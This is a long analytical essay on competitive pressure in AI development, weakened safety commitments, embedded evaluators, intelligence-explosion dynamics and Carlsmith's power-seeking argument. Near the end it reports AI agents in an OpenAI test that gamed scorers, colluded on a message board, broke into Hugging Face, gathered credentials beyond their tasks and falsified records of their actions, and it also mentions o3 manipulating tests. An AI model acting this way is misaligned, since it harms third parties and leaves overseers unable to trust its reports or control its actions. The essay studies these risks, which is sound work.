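There is plenty of evidence that AI developers are rushing. In 2025, for instance, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. It is harder to find evidence that this haste has reduced safety, because companies rarely explain why they drop a precaution.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that dates from 2023, used to set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without that commitment. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead",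 according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

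Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is much like the leader in the two-team model, which takes only as much extra care as its lead allows. If all the competitors near the frontier have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

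None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, which is the case that worries people who accept premise 2. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly, and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

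The changes described so far are documented, as is Anthropic's explanation for its own, but that explanation may be incomplete. Saying that rivals left it no choice is more flattering to a company than admitting that a promise had become burdensome. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that newspapers which blamed competitive pressure oversimplified but were not wrong, and he reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word. Whether or not competition was the full reason, it gave Anthropic at least a respectable excuse for dropping the commitment.

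Other changes have no clear link to competition. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full safety assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that theft by employees hardly affected the dangers in question. Both explanations are plausible. Nothing in the policy's change log proves that Anthropic changed the standards because meeting them would have slowed it down, though a sceptic may suspect so.

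OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions press reports that the company never gave the team the fifth of its computing power that it had promised. OpenAI's commercial products needed the same chips, so competition is a likely reason, though not an established one. A critic's 2024 post, *GPT-4o System Card*, repeats reports that OpenAI also rushed the safety evaluations of GPT-4o.

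In April 2025 METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, less than it had for the earlier o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour, and that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch, but this doesn't address METR's complaint about how little time it had.

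### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have given outsiders more access to their models over time, which suggests that competition does not simply erode safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's use of outside testing before release back to GPT-4 and describes a broad set of such tests for GPT-5, including tests for deception and offensive hacking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during those two months, including the models' unedited reasoning.

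In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced a bigger step. It had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, who get company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They will publish their own assessments of Anthropic's risks and practices. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic can't veto these assessments but can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

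Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It works with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and in October was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

Critics doubt that this amounts to supervision. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, wrote before the details were public that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work in the same research centre as METR. An accountant with similar links to a client would probably have to decline the audit. According to its own *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it does avoid one common conflict of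 interest.

Funding for embedded evaluation may become a problem as the field grows. Anthropic has brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

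Unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop, METR can only publish its findings. Publication could still help with the problem that the RAND paper describes, because a company that can see its rivals keeping their safeguards has less reason to drop its own. For that to work, every serious competitor would have to let evaluators in, on terms similar enough that the findings can be compared.

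The companies' conduct in 2026 roughly fits a narrower version of premise 2, in which competition most strongly discourages precautions that take time. Anthropic grew more willing to accept outside scrutiny even as it backed away from promising a pause. Disclosure means some lost secrecy and embarrassment for a company, but it doesn't give a competitor the lead as a pause might.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

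Garekar reports that David Sacks thought Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. His advice that worried companies simply slow down has some merit. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model this year, and a company that truly believed the model might end civilization would have a strong reason not to train it.

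The companies reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Semafor reports that, around the time of Anthropic's policy change, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators. If competitors are close behind, the companies are largely right about the effect on the world as a whole. But a company that stopped would still prevent the harm its own future models might have done, such as escaping or helping a terrorist.

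Anthropic's version of the reply also assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it. Any developer can say this about itself, but they can't all be right. If Anthropic and OpenAI each keep racing because each believes the other is less careful, at least one of them is making the world more dangerous by its own standard. Sacks's remedy would work for a developer with a comfortable lead or little to lose, but no frontier developer is currently willing to say it is in either position.

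Product liability, which Sacks raises, also gives developers a reason not to cut back on safety, and reputation should do the same. Businesses don't want to buy an AI agent that wrecks their network. Abraham and colleagues concede that they left out a similar effect, in which minor accidents could provoke a public backlash that stalls a hasty developer and shrinks the advantage it was racing for.

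Customer demand, liability and concern for reputation probably explain a good deal of the safety work that companies do without any legal duty. But customers reward only the safety they can see. They notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent deletes files, but not whether a company monitored its unreleased models during training or how close those models came to doing something worse. Liability is limited too, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. And Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in full view of people who care about such commitments, which did some damage to its reputation and suggests that it expected keeping the commitment to hurt it more.

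### Whether anyone can win

In TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace (2023) objects to comparing AI development to an arms race. In a classic arms race, one side can get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing could be the losing move even for the side that finishes first. Grace instead compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that the others might sprint, and that he would sprint more carefully than they would.

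Grace's point is a strong argument that countries shouldn't race, but a weaker one that they won't. *Racing to the Precipice* includes disasters that ruin the winner, and its teams still cut their precautions because they regard a rival's victory as nearly as bad. The man on the ice also runs. Grace herself notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but matters a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune, who are the ones racing.

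Her argument could change behaviour if enough of the competitors believed it, since a high enough estimate of the shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game with a stable, cautious outcome. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries estimate the danger alike, but real countries may not, and then the more optimistic one has the greater influence. A government that considers the danger a hoax will accelerate, and a worried rival that expects this does better to accelerate too. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. When many actors judge independently whether something is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone. They cite a study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

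### Whether the United States and China are racing

Official American documents describe AI development as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

It is much less clear that China is racing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if politicians think that regulation would let China win.

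Rendall and colleagues find that the evidence currently supports him. China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. US policy has also been inconsistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which does not fit a race for supremacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may prioritize spreading AI through its economy over building the most advanced models.

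This evidence has limits. A government that intended to win such a race would have good reasons not to announce it. Chinese companies can also try to match the best American models for ordinary commercial reasons, which would put pressure on their American rivals whatever the Chinese government wants.

Premise 2 does not depend on a race with China. When Anthropic explained why it had dropped its pause commitment, it wrote about other AI developers, and its closest competitors are American. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the China-based objection to regulation is much weaker, but the commercial pressure remains, and American law could address it. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly that talk of a race could start one, because if Beijing concludes from American speeches that a race has begun, it will have a reason to join.

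## Whether AI could advance faster than people can correct it

Most dangerous technologies became safe only after they had killed people. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. No law had required the company to test the medicine, so Congress passed one the next year. Steamboat boilers exploded for decades before Congress set up an effective inspection service in 1852. In both cases, the lack of early rules led to many deaths but never threatened humanity.

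Slow responses have worked even against global dangers. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. Thirteen years was soon enough because the ozone thinned slowly. History is a slightly biased guide, since nobody would have survived to record a technology that killed everyone, but people who expect AI to follow the usual pattern can point to many precedents.

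The third premise of the argument is that AI will break the pattern by advancing too fast. Suppose an effective rule comes two years after a serious accident. If AI progress doubles in pace, the rule will apply to systems that are four years ahead, at the old pace, of the ones that caused the accident. If progress is ten times faster, they will be twenty years ahead.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that when each new model is a much bigger jump than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. He adds that faster research would probably speed up the creation of risks more than it sped up safety work or public deliberation, and that a single misaligned AI that helped build its successors could corrupt them all.

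### Research that speeds up research

People who expect such speed usually cite recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish a loop in software, where AI finds better algorithms and training methods, from slower loops in chip design and chip manufacture. The software loop needs no new factories, so one company could run it on the chips it already has.

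Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which can be defined as the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Efficiency here means how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of the total amount of research takes 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much work. With returns of 2, AI has become four times as efficient, so the next doubling takes six months. With returns of one half, AI has become about 1.4 times as efficient, so the next doubling takes about 17 months.

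| Returns | Months for each of four successive doublings of total research | Gain in AI's efficiency | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 256-fold | under 2 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16-fold | 4 years |
| ½ | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 4-fold | over 7 years |

Economists usually write the same idea as a differential equation,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is the efficiency or capability of AI and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $r$ is 1.5, 1 and 0 for the three rows of the table. Growth is exponential when $r = 1$ and slower than that when $r$ is smaller. When $r$ is larger, $A$ becomes infinite on a definite future date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The claim is only that the equation could fit for a while, and that AI might improve enormously in that time.

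### How short a research cycle can become

Ord mainly objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. Someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of accelerating improvement in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers and need two years to double the speed of those computers, the next doubling will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

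The example works only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, and no singularity can occur no matter how much each cycle adds. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth during an explosion would accelerate as AI took over from human researchers, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off.

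This makes an explosion less dramatic but not safe. Ord stresses that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress each year and many of the same dangers. Premise 3 therefore requires only a large speed-up that lasts longer than institutions take to react, not a singularity or even returns above 1.

Ord also shows that measuring returns for a year or two cannot settle the matter. If a capability index grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential but would still not point to a singularity. Measured returns above 1 are only weak evidence for an explosion, because the returns could fall later. He suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times.

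### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth of this kind is improbable, and that predicting it requires much stronger evidence than its advocates have offered. His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest, and that chips are approaching physical limits. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings.

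The chess example is weaker than it looks. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, are logarithmic. An improvement that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

Thorstad's point about ideas is stronger, but it doesn't settle the question either. Economists often describe research with the equation

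$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, allows for duplicated work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive $\beta$ eventually slows growth. But if AI does the research, every gain in efficiency also adds researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. The exponent on $A$ then becomes $1 + \lambda - \beta$, and growth accelerates whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. For example, with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$, progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find.

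Chips are a poor example for Thorstad on this test. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and over the same decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which gives returns of roughly 5. Bloom and his colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy implies returns of only about a third. AI software could resemble either. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that its returns are around 1.2 but consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

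Bottlenecks are a harder objection for believers in an explosion to answer. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Human teams face a similar limit, which came up in discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can substitute for the other half, even instant coding will at most double output.

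### AI as a normal technology

Thorstad doubts that AI's abilities can grow explosively. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that fast-growing abilities would change the world as fast as many people fear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI with familiar tools and that it will transform society over decades.

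They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around the motors and retrain their workers. Hospitals, banks and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators watch them. If AI methods suddenly improved in the laboratory, all these organizations would still have to adopt them. Rendall and colleagues report a similar objection from other sceptics, who note that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

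Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to favour resilience over prevention. A resilient society has enough separate defences to absorb an accident and recover from it. They argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few organizations and make society more fragile, because one failure could then do more damage.

Some dangers don't depend on wide adoption, which is a problem for this argument. The agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, for example, attacked outside systems during testing. AI laboratories also adopt their own products unusually quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026 but used them every day by August. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't slow this use of AI to develop AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the Hugging Face incident supports their case for resilience, since Hugging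 Face survived and OpenAI tightened its controls.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeover. Both sides agreed that a very strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree about how likely such AGI is in the near future.

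### Measurements from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, gave unusually detailed figures on AI doing AI research. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day. That overstates the figure, which measures running time, because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

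A second report in November measured success more directly. In October, working without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

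Those who expect an explosion can cite the near tripling of success on the longer tasks in seven months. But sceptics can point out that agents still fail at most tasks longer than two hours, and that high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what researchers hand over to them. OpenAI expects the least automated tasks to become the bottleneck, and says that computing power also limits progress. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person, but they also had many more chips than before.

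The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these data contradict the popular forecasts. Those forecasts often rely on METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish with a given reliability, based on the time a person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolating this measure gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's agents can manage in real work at 80% reliability, and 41 times longer than Google's can. By his figures, OpenAI's agents reach that reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

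Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, because their tasks are tidy and have clear answers. But 80% is a demanding standard for research. Some real tasks may be impossible for people too, an objection he discusses. An agent that succeeds half the time can also be very useful if its work is easy to check. His comparison is good evidence against full automation in the next few months, but weaker evidence about how much partial automation speeds up a laboratory.

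### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

To measure the speed-up itself, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

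The main public evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's team also saw private evidence that it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

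Even so, METR's finding is the strongest current evidence for premise 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding also surprised some experts who take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

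A doubling of pace does not by itself prove that AI is accelerating its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an almost equally large acceleration across the industry in April 2024, when AI could contribute little to research. It coincided with the first models trained to reason at length and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. New methods like these can speed up progress for a while without an intelligence explosion. But Anthropic's doubling comes on top of this earlier acceleration, because METR's comparison period began only in March 2024.

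### Algorithms and computing power

A software explosion is possible only if better algorithms can keep improving AI without a growing supply of chips. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate that the computing power needed fell threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, but estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's estimate is for matching capabilities already shown to be possible, which is presumably easier than reaching new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the reduction at about sixfold a year.

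Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, a threshold that some laws use to identify frontier models. If better ideas matter more than more computing power, AI that produces ideas could greatly speed up AI development.

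Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan objects that this measure does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning afterwards. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A company could therefore make its models much more capable with little change in loss, so a limit based on loss alone would not restrict some of the progress it was meant to control.

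Kaplan's account doesn't settle the dispute over bottlenecks, because he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some ideas help only at large scale. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over an older design grows as models get bigger. Past gains that seem to come from better ideas alone may have depended on a growing supply of chips. If so, a software loop with a fixed supply of chips would slow down sooner than we would expect from the yearly figures.

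### Who can respond in time

AI companies can correct mistakes quickly when they notice them and want to. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow research as a whole. In August OpenAI imposed further security rules on its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to such models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% within a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop.

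Governments have been much slower. On 6 December, more than four months after OpenAI's discovery, the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies about their escaped agents. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about nine months. That gap is still manageable, but at Ord's tenfold pace the same period would bring nearly four years of progress.

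Warnings can also arrive late. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in November. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while one of the main indicators in its private report implied a factor of 1.97.

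## How humans could lose control of AI systems

Fast progress is dangerous only if something goes wrong that people would need time to fix. The best-known example is an AI system that works against its developers' intentions and that nobody manages to stop.

How serious a loss of control would be depends on how the term is defined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects the main definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes any case in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under this definition, a laboratory could lose control and regain it a day later. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", which is much closer to an existential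 risk.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it properly. Passive loss can happen even if the AI behaves well, and is part of gradual disempowerment. Active loss requires a longer chain of causes than passive loss.

### From a wrong goal to a permanent loss

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith works through this chain in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), starting with AI systems that can plan and act. Such a system has a goal in the sense that it keeps choosing actions likely to lead to a certain result and tries others when those fail, whether or not it feels anything about the result.

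An AI system may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, because training rewards what developers can measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is harmless in a game, but it can do damage when an agent has access to real computers.

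Money, computing power, access to other systems and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well enough has a reason to acquire this kind of power even if nobody trained it to. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technology. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or evade the people cleaning it up.

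For humans to lose control, they would also have to miss the fault or fail to fix it. A system with a long-term goal has reason to behave well while its developers can easily switch it off, so good behaviour under supervision is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Carlsmith expects serious failures to provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to build less nuclear power. These reactions might come too late if capabilities rose very fast. They might also address individual failures without solving the underlying technical problem, especially if safe methods were so expensive that careful developers fell behind careless ones.

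Lastly, the loss of control has to be permanent. If a system had made enough copies of itself, getting rid of them might mean shutting down the internet or destroying most of the world's computers, and people might refuse to do that. Humans could share power with such systems instead. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, since the systems would still have reason to seek more power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

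Carlsmith turned the chain into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
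| 3. Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of these systems do seek power, causing more than \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the product of all six:

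$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

He hesitated most over premise 3. He thought it would be very hard to build a capable system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it encounters, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults. The damage in premise 4 is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. He gave a 35% chance that the damage would not reach that level, largely because smaller incidents would come first and people would respond to them. He gave premise 5 a 40% chance because disempowering everyone would be another very large step.

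In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Because the estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, doubling any one of them doubles it, and the two at 40% could increase the most.

| Change to the 2021 figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 and 2 treated as certain | 9.9% |
| Premise 3 raised from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premise 5 lowered from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
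| Premises 1 and 2 certain, premise 5 at 10% | 2.5% |

The second row is relevant in 2026 because companies now compete to build agents that plan and act over days. This makes premise 2 hard to deny, and premise 1 looks much more likely than 65%. Someone who accepts both premises and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets about 10%, even if they are no more pessimistic about alignment or society's ability to respond than he was in 2021.

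These numbers are all uncertain. When Carlsmith used his own low and high guesses, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His estimate may be too low, because people are reluctant to call any single premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. But the estimate may also be too high. He admits that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that very specific predictions about the future usually turn out wrong.

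### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

Some agents that could not solve their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research helped conduct, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to.

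The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers that the tasks required, but they had read that the scoring program would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. The behavior seems to have started because some tasks were impossible or nearly impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

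Several links in Carlsmith's chain appear here on a small scale. The agents collected login credentials and administrator access that did not help with their own tasks but might help the group later. OpenAI describes these as "instrumentally useful to the collective". Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment or unethical, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent waited until another posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorization. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data.

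Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Whenever an agent explained a falsification in its reasoning, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but investigators depend on the same records.

The people in charge were slow to notice. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20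 July.

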